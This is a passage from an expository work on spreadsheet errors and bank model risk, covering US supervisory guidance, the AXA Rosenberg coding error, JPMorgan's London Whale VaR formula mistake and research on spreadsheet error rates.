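Accounts of the outcome conflict. Above the Law wrote in October that the young lawyer's ordeal had come to "a merciful end" in court, but its source was Barclays' request itself. Stokdyk reports that Barclays' lawyers were still arguing for the request on 5 November. Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013) claims that Barclays was forced to accept losses on 179 "toxic deals", but cites no ruling or amount. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion on Motions Seeking Modification of the Sale Order* (2011) concerns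 a separate attempt by Lehman to reopen the sale, so it does not settle the question.

Fortune's version is doubtful for another reason. Crapo, in *Lehman Brothers Dismantles in Bankruptcy*, explains that the sale included many contracts with Lehman's suppliers, and that Barclays had agreed to pay any overdue bills on those it took over. Barclays also had until 19 November to add more contracts, so an "N" in September may only have meant that it had not yet added a contract. If the 179 were supplier contracts, keeping them would have meant paying some overdue bills and buying services that Barclays did not need, and the word "toxic" would be wrong.

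## Bank supervisors define model risk, 2000 to 2011

Auditors applying section 404 look at a spreadsheet only if an error in it could reach the published accounts. Banks also use spreadsheets to price trades and measure risk, and a mistake there can lose money long before it shows up in the accounts. American bank supervisors addressed these uses in their guidance on models. The guidance hardly mentioned spreadsheets, but its April 2011 definition of a model was broad enough to include many of them.

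Models became more important to supervisors in 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) points out that the committee's text did not mention model risk. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that Croll compared with the City of London, collapsed. One of its typical trades was to buy company bonds and bet against US government bonds, expecting their prices to keep moving together. The fund assumed a correlation of 96%, which gave the trade a monthly volatility of about 8%. At a correlation of 85%, the volatility would have been 19%, and the actual correlation had been as low as 75% in 1992.

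### The bulletin of 2000

On 30 May 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, sent them a nine-page bulletin titled *Model Validation*. OCC staff had seen several banks suffer serious consequences after relying on wrong prices or reading too much into a model's results, and many more avoid large losses only by luck.

The OCC wanted people independent of the builders to test each model before the bank used it. It also wanted banks to keep a catalogue of their models and prevent unapproved changes to the code. One reason was that a trader could hide losses by slightly changing an assumption about future interest rates, and senior managers were unlikely to notice the change. The OCC called managing risk with untested models "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice", using the legal phrase for conduct that allows a US supervisor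 to act against a bank.

Spreadsheets appear once in the bulletin, as an example of models simple enough to test cheaply. The OCC's method was to have someone else build an identical model from scratch. If the results agreed exactly, the two models were very unlikely to contain the same error.

Having a second person rebuild the model is a good test for slips. If two people each get 2% of formulas wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both get a given formula wrong only once in 2,500 times, and even then they will seldom make the same mistake. But two analysts who learned the same wrong method will agree, so the OCC also asked for a separate review of the theory. Rebuilding also takes a lot of work when a model has more than 2,000 unique formulas, as Mercer's project finance models did on average. For complex models, the OCC suggested reading the code line by line, which it admitted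 was not foolproof, or comparing the results with those of a well-tested model.

Bank staff might not think of a spreadsheet as a model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, raised this problem in *Model Governance* (2005), an article in its magazine for examiners. The article gives the example of a spreadsheet that estimates how much a bank should set aside for bad loans. It may not look like a model, but its result goes straight into the accounts. The FDIC thought a short written procedure, a password and a periodic check by internal auditors might be enough for simple spreadsheets.

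The OCC's bulletin was in force throughout the financial crisis. By then many large banks used "economic capital" models to estimate how much capital they needed to survive all but the worst year in about 2,000. Brown and colleagues compare these estimates with actual losses at 16 institutions. Four institutions lost at least one and a half times their estimate in a single year. Because all 16 went through the same crisis, their results are not independent, but a loss that size should have been extremely rare at any of them. Supervisors had not formally reviewed these models, because banks used them for internal purposes.

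Brown and colleagues argue that many people knew the weaknesses of the models behind mortgage investments, and that banks used them anyway without proper controls. If so, more testing would not have been enough, and banks also needed to limit how people used the models. Brown had co-signed the OCC's bulletin, and by 2015 all three worked for a consultancy with banks as clients, so they had an interest in presenting model risk as a serious problem that needed expert staff. But their account fits the supervisors' next step, which extended the guidance from testing models to every stage of building and using them.

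### The guidance of April 2011

On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued 21 pages of guidance on managing model risk. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC (2011) published the same text as Bulletin 2011-12 and withdrew its 2000 bulletin. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance in 2026.

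The Federal Reserve and the OCC defined a model as any quantitative method that turns data into "quantitative estimates" with the help of theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. A model has an input part, a processing part and a reporting part. The definition does not depend on the software, so a calculation that counts as a model in a program also counts as one in Excel or on paper. A method that relies on expert judgment is also a model if its result is a number.

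The word "estimates" separates models from simple calculations. A spreadsheet that adds up the deposits at each branch produces a total that is either right or wrong, while the loan sheet estimates a price from an assumption about what investors want. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, later explained that spreadsheets that only add up figures, or whose output is certain, can be "tools", which need lighter controls. Each bank decides which of its spreadsheets are models, but the OCC considers it sound practice to keep an inventory of the tools too.

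Some spreadsheets are hard to classify. The accruals sheet that illustrated PwC's five steps multiplies a known monthly fee by a known number of months, so it is probably a tool. If the accountant had to guess how much work a supplier had done but not yet billed, the same multiplication would produce an estimate.

The 2011 text also mentions spreadsheets only once, in a passage on checking that a model runs as designed. It describes spreadsheets and other user-built applications as "particularly prone to model risk", whereas the OCC had mentioned spreadsheets in 2000 as the easy case. The supervisors did not explain the change or list any controls specifically for spreadsheets. The definition of a model mattered more than this remark, because a spreadsheet that met it was subject to the rest of the guidance.

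Supervisors traced model risk mainly to errors in a model's data, theory or formulas, and to banks using sound models for the wrong purpose. A bank can misuse a model without intending to. The loan sheet does not allow for early repayment, but this hardly matters while new loans cost 8%, because borrowers have little reason to repay a 6% loan early. If the market rate falls to 4%, the sheet values the loan at $1,089,036, but a borrower who is free to repay early can borrow more cheaply elsewhere and repay the $1,000,000. The sheet's value is then $89,036 too high, although its formulas have not changed.

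Supervisors' main remedy for both causes was "effective challenge". This means that objective, informed people examine a model critically, find its limits and get it changed. It depends on three conditions:

- **Incentives.** Challengers should gain nothing from the model's approval. The supervisors warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them.
- **Competence.** They need to understand both the mathematics and the business. Some of the spreadsheet reviewers in the survey by Coster and colleagues would have failed this condition.
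- **Influence.** Someone has to act on their objections. At Credit Suisse, the junior staff who checked prices saw discrepancies for months but deferred to the traders.

### One loan spreadsheet, from inventory to yearly review

Suppose the invented bank is American and has made 200 loans identical to the one in the original sheet. At an 8% return, they are worth about $184 million. The bank uses the spreadsheet to value the loans in its accounts and to decide what price to accept when it sells some of them.

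The bank first enters the spreadsheet in its inventory of models. The entry names the people responsible for building and testing the spreadsheet, and records where its inputs come from, where its results go and when the next test is due. It should also state any restriction, such as "not for loans that the borrower can repay early". One person or department keeps the inventory for the whole bank, so that managers can see, for example, that six other models use the same 8%.

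Before the bank relies on the spreadsheet, someone other than its builder validates it, starting with its **conceptual soundness**. The validator checks whether discounting the payments is a sensible way to value these loans and whether there is good evidence for the 8%. The supervisors also recommended testing how much the result changes when the inputs change. At 9% instead of 8%, the portfolio is worth about $7.4 million less, so a small disagreement about the rate matters more than most of the formulas.

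Another recommended test is to enter extreme inputs. At a return of 0%, each loan in this spreadsheet should be worth the sum of its payments, $1,300,000. A sheet that leaves out the first payment shows $1,240,000. One in which somebody has typed 721,418 over the last formula shows $961,418, and one that refers to the wrong interest rate still shows $1,000,000. The test takes a few seconds and exposes all three errors, but it cannot show whether borrowers will pay.

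**Ongoing monitoring** begins once the bank is using the spreadsheet. Staff compare the amounts and interest rates with the loan contracts and check that nobody has changed a formula without approval. They may also compare the results with those of another model. If the results differ, staff have to find out why, since either model could be wrong.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the estimates with actual results. If the spreadsheet values each loan at $920,146 but the bank sells ten of them for about $905,000 each, buyers are asking for a return of about 8.4%. One low price might be a buyer's luck, but ten suggest that the spreadsheet's 8% rate is out of date and that the other 190 loans are overvalued by almost $3 million in total.

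At least once a year, the bank reviews whether the spreadsheet still works as intended and whether the testing is still sufficient. The review can be short if nothing has changed. But if the bank has begun to offer loans that borrowers can repay early, it must either give the spreadsheet a new method and validate it again, or keep those loans out of it. Internal auditors then check that the bank has done this work, without repeating it.

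An auditor working under section 404 would ask different questions about the same file:

| | Section 404 auditor | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The value of loans in the accounts | The bank's inventory of models |
| Main concern | Whether a material misstatement could get through | Whether the model is sound and the bank uses it properly |
| Use in pricing loan sales | Usually of little interest | As important as its use in the accounts |
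| A manager's review that would catch a large error | May make detailed testing unnecessary | Does not replace validation |
| Outcome | A published opinion on the company's controls | Findings that normally stay confidential |

The supervisors' guidance and accounting rules can also conflict. Supervisors accepted that a bank might allow for uncertainty by deliberately choosing a cautious figure, as long as it could justify the adjustment. Taking 2% off the loans would lower their value by $3.7 million. In published accounts, however, a deliberately low figure can be a misstatement, just as a high one can. A footnote in the guidance therefore requires any such adjustment to figures in the accounts to follow accounting rules.

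Brown and colleagues estimated in 2015 that validating one model took four to eight weeks, and that a large bank often built 50 to 150 models just for the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. At six weeks each, a single team would need more than 11 years to validate 100 models one after another. This workload gave banks a reason to decide that a spreadsheet was not a model. The guidance also did not guarantee good practice, as the London Whale case at JPMorgan showed within a year.

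### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

Moving a calculation from a spreadsheet to properly written software can prevent accidental overwriting but not coding mistakes. AXA Rosenberg, a California fund manager, chose shares with a computer model that made most decisions without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes program code throughout and never mentions a spreadsheet.

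One part of the model forecast each share's performance, and another estimated its risk. A third part, the Optimizer, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk part, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the Optimizer. Some risks arrived as percentages and others as decimals. The Optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals, but the programmers' code didn't do this.

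In an invented example, the Optimizer receives the risk specific to one oil company as 20, meaning 20%, and the risk the company shares with the rest of the oil industry as 0.15, meaning 15%. Without the conversion, it would treat the industry risk as 0.15%, a hundredth of its true size, and could fill a portfolio with oil shares as if their risks were almost unrelated. Clients did complain that their portfolios held too much in certain industries. If Pryor's guess is right, mixed-up units may also have caused Kodak's severance error, which was in a spreadsheet.

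The firm's simulations before it introduced the new version did not reveal the error, and nobody independent checked the code. In June 2009 an employee working on the next version compared it with the current one and noticed unexpected results. He traced them to the missing conversion and urged his superiors to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and to wait until the next version was ready to correct it, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011).

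The employee was competent and willing to object, but he had no influence. Rosenberg had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the company, and only he and a small group of trusted colleagues could see all the code. A London team investigating clients' complaints had to work out from tests what was wrong, and staff did not admit the error to the team until September. The firm corrected the model between September and November 2009. Some members of the committee that approved the first correction did not know it fixed a mistake. In October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Clients learned of the error in April 2010, two weeks after the firm told SEC examiners who had come to inspect it.

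The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios. Consultants hired by the firm estimated the losses at $216.8 million by calculating what each portfolio would have earned without it. The SEC did not calculate how much of the loss occurred after June 2009 and would have been prevented by a prompt correction. AXA Rosenberg repaid the full amount and paid a $25 million penalty. The SEC's case was mainly about the concealment, but it also faulted the firm for putting the code into use without enough quality control. That September, the SEC (2011) announced that Rosenberg had agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither he nor the firm admitted or denied the findings.

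## The London Whale, 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives held by a small trading team in London. The head trader, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his trades were big enough to move prices. His unit calculated its value at risk (VaR) in spreadsheets, and one of the formulas was wrong. The bank still earned $21.3 billion that year, and the losses did not threaten its solvency, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014).

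A task force of JPMorgan managers led by the senior executive Michael Cavanagh published its findings in January 2013. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, published in March 2013. Senate staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded phone calls and message exchanges. Iksil and three former colleagues in London declined to give interviews, so their side comes mostly from what they wrote and said at the time.

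Fortune (2013) quoted Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, who doubted that a review directed by JPMorgan's own employees could be unbiased. His doubt is a good reason for caution where the bank excused its leaders, but it matters less for the task force's findings about the spreadsheets, because those findings embarrassed the bank.

### A portfolio over its limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. In 2006 it began trading credit derivatives, which the bank described as a hedge against credit losses elsewhere in its business. In the simplest kind, the buyer pays a regular premium for protection, and the seller pays out if a particular company fails to repay its debts. Traders can also buy or sell protection on an index of many companies.

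The price of protection changes daily, so a trader can lose money even if no company defaults. Suppose a bank has sold five years of protection on $1 billion of debt for 1% a year, and the market price then rises to 1.1%. The bank now collects $1 million a year less than a new seller would, so its position has lost roughly $5 million.

During 2011 the London portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion, measured by the debt its contracts covered. In December senior managers told the investment office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions, but the traders estimated that this would cost between $400 million and $516 million, so they sold protection to offset the protection they had already bought. They kept adding to both sides, and by the end of March 2012 the portfolio covered $157 billion of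 debt.

JPMorgan calculated VaR by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, and expected losses to exceed it on about one day in 20. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank.

On 16 January 2012 the London trades pushed both the investment office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The bank stayed over for four days. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was notified, and a subordinate of the office's chief risk officer suggested waiting for a new VaR model that was nearly ready. On 23 January the bank's risk staff asked for a temporary limit of $140 million and told Dimon that the new model would cut the investment office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. Dimon replied, "I approve." The investment office's own limit rose to $105 million, which the traders exceeded within days.

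### Building and approving the new model

The new model was only partly a response to the breach. Patrick Hagan, the investment office's senior quantitative analyst, had started work on related models in the summer of 2011. That autumn Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised both Hagan and Iksil, asked for a replacement for the VaR model the office used every day. Hagan, who had never designed a VaR model before that year, finished this one in about two months and felt rushed.

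There was a reasonable argument for replacing the old model. Losses should exceed an accurate one-day-in-20 VaR on 12 or 13 trading days a year, but Hagan said that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR once in the previous year. If daily losses were independent, the chance of this with an accurate model would be 0.95 to the power 250, or about one in 370,000. Losses on neighbouring days are related, so the true chance was higher, but the record still suggests that the old model overstated risk in 2011.

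Martin-Artajo had another reason for wanting lower figures. On 22 December he sent Ina Drew, the head of the investment office, a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Changes to the models would provide $7 billion of the cut, including $0.5 billion from VaR, and reducing the portfolio only $2 billion.

After the January breach, he told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the group that reviewed models. JPMorgan's task force found some evidence that the pressure had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers did notice that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone". They asked the investment office to automate it, but nobody set a deadline or checked whether the work was done.

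JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. This time the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results, and they did little testing against past profits and losses because the investment office lacked the data. They approved the new model on 30 January, and the bank applied it to positions from 27 January.

Hagan, who had designed the model, then also ran it. He told the subcommittee that he never got the money for a database to supply the trading data, so he typed it into several spreadsheets each day, which often took hours. The task force reported that staff frequently changed formulas and code, with too few controls. In April, staff found a fault in the market data that had made the VaR about $10 million too low for five trading days. The subcommittee also reported that the model contained a component by Hagan that the reviewers had never tested or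 approved.

This fell well short of the "effective challenge" that supervisors had asked for in April 2011. Hagan worked for the people whose risk he was measuring. The reviewers were independent of the traders but had little influence.

The OCC, which supervised the bank, later found that this weakness extended beyond the London portfolio. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, pointed out to regulators in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a May 2013 letter, that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models its own reviewers had rejected. But the OCC had itself missed a chance to intervene in January 2012, when it asked no questions about the bank's routine notices that a new model would nearly halve the investment office's VaR.

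### VaR before and after

The subcommittee obtained daily figures from both models. The figures for the whole first quarter come from a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012).

| Investment office's VaR | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million | −50% |
| First quarter, as published | $129 million | $67 million | −48% |
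| 6 April 2012 | $192 million | $68 million | −65% |

Hagan was surprised when Senate investigators showed him the size of the first drop, and said he had not known about it at the time. Nobody at the bank seems to have questioned the drop, although it was larger than the 44% the risk staff had predicted.

The new model made the old limit almost meaningless. It put the investment office's risk at $66 million, $29 million below the normal limit, though the office had sold nothing. Staff had proposed lowering the limit to $70 million, but Drew told the subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once". Even the lower limit might not have restrained the traders, because the new model still put the risk at only $68 million on 6 April, after the portfolio had tripled in size.

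### Dividing by the sum

The task force found mistakes in the calculation of correlations and of hazard rates, which estimate how likely a company is to default over a short period. The best-known mistake was in a formula that measured how much a rate had changed. According to the website Forensic Legibility, the spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

Call the old rate *a* and the new rate *b*. The intended formula was

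(b − a) / ((a + b) / 2)

and the spreadsheet contained

(b − a) / (a + b)

The spreadsheet divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the change should have been 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet divided 10 by 210 and got 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every change was half its proper size. This also halved the measured volatility, which describes how widely the changes vary.

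The error could then pass into the VaR, because this kind of model applies past changes to today's prices. Suppose protection costs 2% a year today, and the bank would lose $10 million for every 0.1 percentage points that the price rises. A past rise of 9.5% would raise the price by 0.19 points and cost the bank $19 million. The spreadsheet would record the same day as a rise of 4.8% and a loss of about $9.5 million. If the error halves the losses on all the worst days, it halves the VaR too.

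Someone looking at the sheet could easily have missed the mistake, because a daily change of 4.8% is as believable as one of 9.5%. Entering a rate that rises from 100 to 101 would have exposed it, since the answer should be about 1% and the sheet would have shown 0.5%. Having a second person calculate a few changes independently, a method the OCC had recommended in 2000, would also have exposed it.

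### Error or design?

Neither the task force nor the subcommittee worked out how much of the $66 million fall came from the formula and how much from the model's design. The task force said only that the error probably had the effect of "muting volatility by a factor of two" and lowering the VaR.

Hagan gave the only figure that helps to separate the effect of the new model's design from that of the mistakes. He told the subcommittee that the new model's results were generally about 20% lower than the old one's. If the design was responsible for that 20%, it would have reduced the January figure from $132 million to about $106 million, and mistakes would account for the other $40 million, or 60% of the fall. But the estimate is shaky, because Hagan may have got the 20% from the same faulty spreadsheets. He had also written in 2011 that the method would tend to produce higher figures, and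 he never fully understood why they came out lower.

A correct model could still have given a lower VaR than the old one. In September 2012 JPMorgan introduced a third model, which officials said lowered the whole bank's VaR by about 20%. Competent people can reasonably disagree by that much about the risk of the same trades. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model since the start of 2012, according to *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), an article reposted by Better Markets.

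The formula cannot easily explain the whole difference on 6 April either. Halving every price change should roughly halve the VaR of a simple portfolio, but the new figure that day was 65% lower than the old one. The rest must have come from the design, the data, other errors or the portfolio's more complicated contracts, whose losses are not proportional to price changes.

JPMorgan withdrew the model on 10 May and went back to the old one. The results it published in April had used the new model's lower VaR without mentioning the change. According to another article reposted by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, the bank later told the SEC that it had not needed to disclose the change because it had reversed it before it filed its quarterly report in May.

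### Checking the traders' prices

JPMorgan misstated its profits because of how the traders priced their positions, not because of the VaR error. Many of these contracts had no single market price, only a range between what dealers would pay and what they would charge. The investment office had usually taken the middle of the range, but in late January, as losses mounted, the traders began to choose prices nearer the end that favoured them.

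For five days in March, a junior trader kept a spreadsheet comparing the portfolio's reported losses with its losses at middle prices. By 16 March the reported loss for the year was $161 million, but at middle prices it would have been $593 million. On the day of the last entry, Iksil told the junior trader that the growing gap was "getting idiotic". Drew told the subcommittee that she learned of the spreadsheet only in July, after leaving the bank.

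A valuation control group inside the investment office should have caught this. JPMorgan's senior managers learned from internal reviews that the group was "woefully ineffective" and not independent enough of the traders, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013). The bank also admitted to "spreadsheet miscalculations that caused large valuation errors", which the SEC did not quantify in its announcement. These miscalculations were separate from the VaR formula and are the closest link between a spreadsheet mistake and JPMorgan's misstated accounts.

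The firms on the other side of the investment office's trades were the first to notice its prices. A firm that owes money on a derivative usually has to hand over cash or securities as a guarantee, so both sides must agree on what the contract is worth. From March, several of these firms objected to the office's valuations, and the disputed amount reached $690 million. JPMorgan's own investment bank held some of the same contracts and valued them less generously.

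These are the first-quarter losses that the portfolio would have shown under different sets of prices:

| Prices | Loss |
|---|---|
| Traders' prices, as first published | $719 million |
| Middle prices, using the valuation control group's estimate | About $1.23 billion |
| Prices in the restated accounts | About $1.38 billion |
| JPMorgan's investment bank's prices | About $1.47 billion |

On 10 May the bank's controller compared the traders' prices with mid-market prices and largely accepted the traders' prices because they fell within the range that dealers quoted. In June the task force listened to recordings in which the traders disparaged their own prices. The bank concluded that the London staff had not acted in good faith, and on 13 July it restated its first-quarter results, adding $660 million to the loss. It told the subcommittee that the amount was not clearly material for a bank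 of its size, and that it had restated because of the traders' lack of good faith.

In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay the SEC $200 million, part of about $920 million in penalties that also went to the Federal Reserve, the OCC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The SEC's case was about the misstated results and the weak controls behind them, which breached the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. JPMorgan admitted that its senior managers had known by late April 2012 that using its investment bank's prices would add about $750 million to the loss. They did not properly inform the board's audit committee before the bank filed its first-quarter report.

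### Did an Excel error cost $6 billion?

Popular accounts often connect the whole loss to the formula. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* describes the model's errors as masking more than $6 billion of losses. The article reposted by Better Markets goes further, describing the loss as "fueled by" a formula that understated risk.

JPMorgan lost money because its contracts fell in value. The error in its VaR figure could have added to the loss only by letting traders buy contracts that the bank would otherwise have blocked. Whether it did depends on whether the VaR limit restrained the traders, and on whether managers would have enforced the limit if the figure had been right.

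The limit restrained the traders. In March Iksil wrote that the need to reduce VaR and risk-weighted assets had "prevented the book from being long risk enough", meaning that he had wanted to sell more protection. After the new model removed that obstacle, the traders sold much more protection, including $40 billion in March. Dimon told Congress that the new model had allowed them to take more risk and had contributed to the outcome.

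The old model would have shown the investment office over its normal VaR limit from mid-January to May, and at times over the limit for the entire bank. Risk staff calculated in January that each extra $1 billion of protection sold on the main American index added about $1 million to VaR under the old model. At that rate, the March trades alone would have added about $40 million, though not all of them were on that index.

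If the formula had been correct and the design had lowered the VaR by 20%, the January figure would have been about $106 million. That is still above the $95 million limit, so managers would have had to act. But the last time they had to act, they raised the limit, and they took little notice of the other limits.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined five sets of limits and warnings, and the portfolio broke all of them in the first three months of 2012. One was the VaR limit, and the other four used separate measures of risk or loss. From January to April, the portfolio recorded more than 330 breaches. One limit covered the effect of a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the price of protection. The portfolio was 100% over that limit in January, 270% over in early February and more than 1,000% over by mid-April. In a February e-mail exchange about the limit, one person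 replied, "I have no memory of this limit", according to exhibits the subcommittee published.

A more specific warning came from a measure used for capital rules, which estimated what the portfolio could lose in a very bad year. The estimate for 22 February was $6.3 billion, three times the figure in early January. A senior risk manager in the investment office thought the result looked "like garbage". The head of the bank's modelling group explained that the recent increase came from $33 billion of new positions, but Martin-Artajo disputed both the amount and the method. The traders made their largest trades after that.

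The estimate was close to the eventual loss of $6.2 billion, but that does not prove the model was accurate. The estimate was for a loss expected about once in 100 years, and it covered the portfolio before the March trades. Managers should still have investigated it, because it correctly showed where the extra risk came from.

By April the traders had a net position of $82.2 billion in one index. Selling it would have taken 10 to 15 days even if they had made every trade in the market, according to an e-mail in the exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If the contracts had an average of five years left to run, each rise of 0.01 percentage points in the price of protection would have cost about $41 million. The investment office had no limit on how much of one index it could hold, although JPMorgan's investment bank had such limits for the same contracts.

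Drew ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March. Even after the restatement, the first-quarter loss was about $1.4 billion, so roughly $4.8 billion of the $6.2 billion came later, mostly from positions the traders already held and could not sell quickly. They might never have built some of those positions if the VaR had been right and managers had enforced the limit. Neither investigation estimated how much of the loss this would have avoided, but the way managers handled every other limit suggests that a correct formula alone would not have prevented most of it.

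## Later error counts and tests of inspection, from 2007

JPMorgan calculated its VaR with a faulty spreadsheet for more than three months in 2012. By then researchers had better evidence than in 2005 about how many formulas in working spreadsheets are wrong and how many of those errors a reviewer is likely to find.

### A lower error rate

Panko's average cell error rate of 5.2% came mostly from auditors who did not explain how they looked for errors. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) sets out a repeatable procedure and uses it to audit 50 working spreadsheets. These came from consulting firms, a bank, an energy company, a college, a state agency, contacts of the researchers' business school, and websites where software companies display customers' models. The researchers left out trivial spreadsheets and those with broken links or complex macros (small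 programs inside a spreadsheet).

The auditors were students and recent graduates who had used Excel for several years and received about ten hours of training. Each audit had 11 steps. The auditor ran two checking programs, XL Analyst and Spreadsheet Professional, copied the results onto a record sheet, noted the purpose of each worksheet and listed the Excel functions in it. To find errors, the auditor first checked XL Analyst's warnings, then Spreadsheet Professional's maps and warnings. The auditor then read the remaining formulas and changed some inputs to see whether the results responded sensibly. The last two steps were to rate the spreadsheet's design and record the time taken, which averaged 3.25 hours.

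A map shows whether each cell holds a label, a number, an original formula or a copy. In the loan sheet, it would show a formula in C5 and copies in C6 to C9. If somebody had typed 721,418 over the formula in C9, that cell would stand out on the map as a number, even though the sheet itself would look normal.

The auditors examined 270,722 formulas. The error rate depends on whether risky habits count as errors:

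| What counts | Separate mistakes | Cells affected | Cell error rate | Files with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results and risky habits | 483 | 4,855 | 1.79% | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Wrong results only | 281 | 2,353 | 0.87% | 43 of 50 (86%) |

Most of the difference comes from numbers that people type directly into formulas, which is risky because somebody may later update the input cell and forget the number in the formula. Powell and colleagues usually counted such a number as producing a wrong result only when it already conflicted with another figure, as in a sheet that listed inflation as 4% but used 3.5% in a formula.

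Even under the wider definition, the error rate is about a third of Panko's average and close to the 1.3% that remains when Mercer's drafts are left out. But nearly all the files still contained errors, because most had hundreds or thousands of formulas. By the chain formula used earlier, a model with 200 separate formulas and an error rate of 0.87% has about an 83% chance of containing at least one error. The rate also varied widely between files. In 68% of them, fewer than 2% of formulas gave wrong results, but in the worst file 17% did.

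The true rate was probably higher. The auditors could not ask the builders what a formula was for, so they accepted suspicious formulas unless they were sure of a mistake. They also had no way to check most of the input data. On the other hand, the models from the software companies' websites had probably had more testing than an ordinary company file.

### Errors that changed a result

A wrong formula may not affect any important figure. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, the same team measured the effect of errors in 25 spreadsheets from five organizations. Each volunteer supplied a file they had built and understood well. Two researchers audited each file separately, then combined their findings and reviewed them with the builder. They corrected each error the builder confirmed and recorded the change in the most important figure that depended on it.

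The researchers raised 381 points, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Of these, 47 had no effect, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. The other 70 (60%) changed a result.

| Organization | Files with errors, out of 5 | Errors | Errors that changed a result | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company 1 | 4 | 17 | 8 | $110.5 million |
| Large company 2 | 4 | 23 | 17 | $74.0 million |
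| Consulting company | 5 | 7 | 4 | $4.9 million |
| College | 3 | 70 | 41 | $13.4 million |
| Small consulting company | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Of the 58 errors that affected something other than a percentage, 24 changed it by less than $10,000. But in six of the 25 files the largest error was more than $10 million, and four errors changed a figure by more than 100%. These are changes in the value of a cell, and the researchers did not establish that anyone lost money or published a wrong figure.

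The quality of a spreadsheet had little to do with its importance. A medical practice scheduled its nurses and doctors with a nearly perfect spreadsheet, though a mistake would at worst have given somebody two shifts in a row. A large financial firm calculated billions of dollars of tax with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to errors. Few of the builders had formally tested their spreadsheets, and the reason they gave most often was a lack of time. Some knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had left it because it gave the right answer.

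The small consulting company's five clean files are hard to explain. Powell's team credited highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, so the company must have had several people test every cell repeatedly or used a method unknown to researchers. But the company's volunteers chose which files to submit, and the two auditors may have missed errors.

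### Enron's spreadsheets

Companies seldom let outsiders study their spreadsheets, so researchers have had to rely on the few that do. But Enron's e-mails became public during the investigation into the company, and Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2015), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, used them to collect the spreadsheets its staff had sent each other.

Hermans and Murphy-Hill started with about 750,000 e-mails and notes and extracted 265,586 attachments, of which 51,572 were Excel files. They removed duplicates by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, which left 16,189 files, and they could analyse 15,770 of these. Of the files analysed, 9,120 contained formulas, with more than 20 million in total.

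Excel displays an error code when it cannot calculate a formula, such as #DIV/0! when the formula divides by zero or #REF! when it refers to a cell that no longer exists. Error codes appeared in 2,205 files, or 24% of those with formulas. About 8% of all the formulas showed a code. This rate is not comparable with the 1.79% that Powell's auditors counted as errors, because a code in one cell usually spreads to every formula that uses it. A single Enron file had 83,273 error codes.

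Some of the codes are harmless. A formula that divides by next month's sales will show #DIV/0! until the sales figures arrive. A larger problem is that Excel displays a code only when it fails to get an answer. When the analyst in the loan example discounted the payments at 6% instead of 8%, the sheet showed £1,000,000 and no code. JPMorgan's formula also produced a believable number every day. Software cannot count such errors automatically because it has no record of what the builder meant to calculate.

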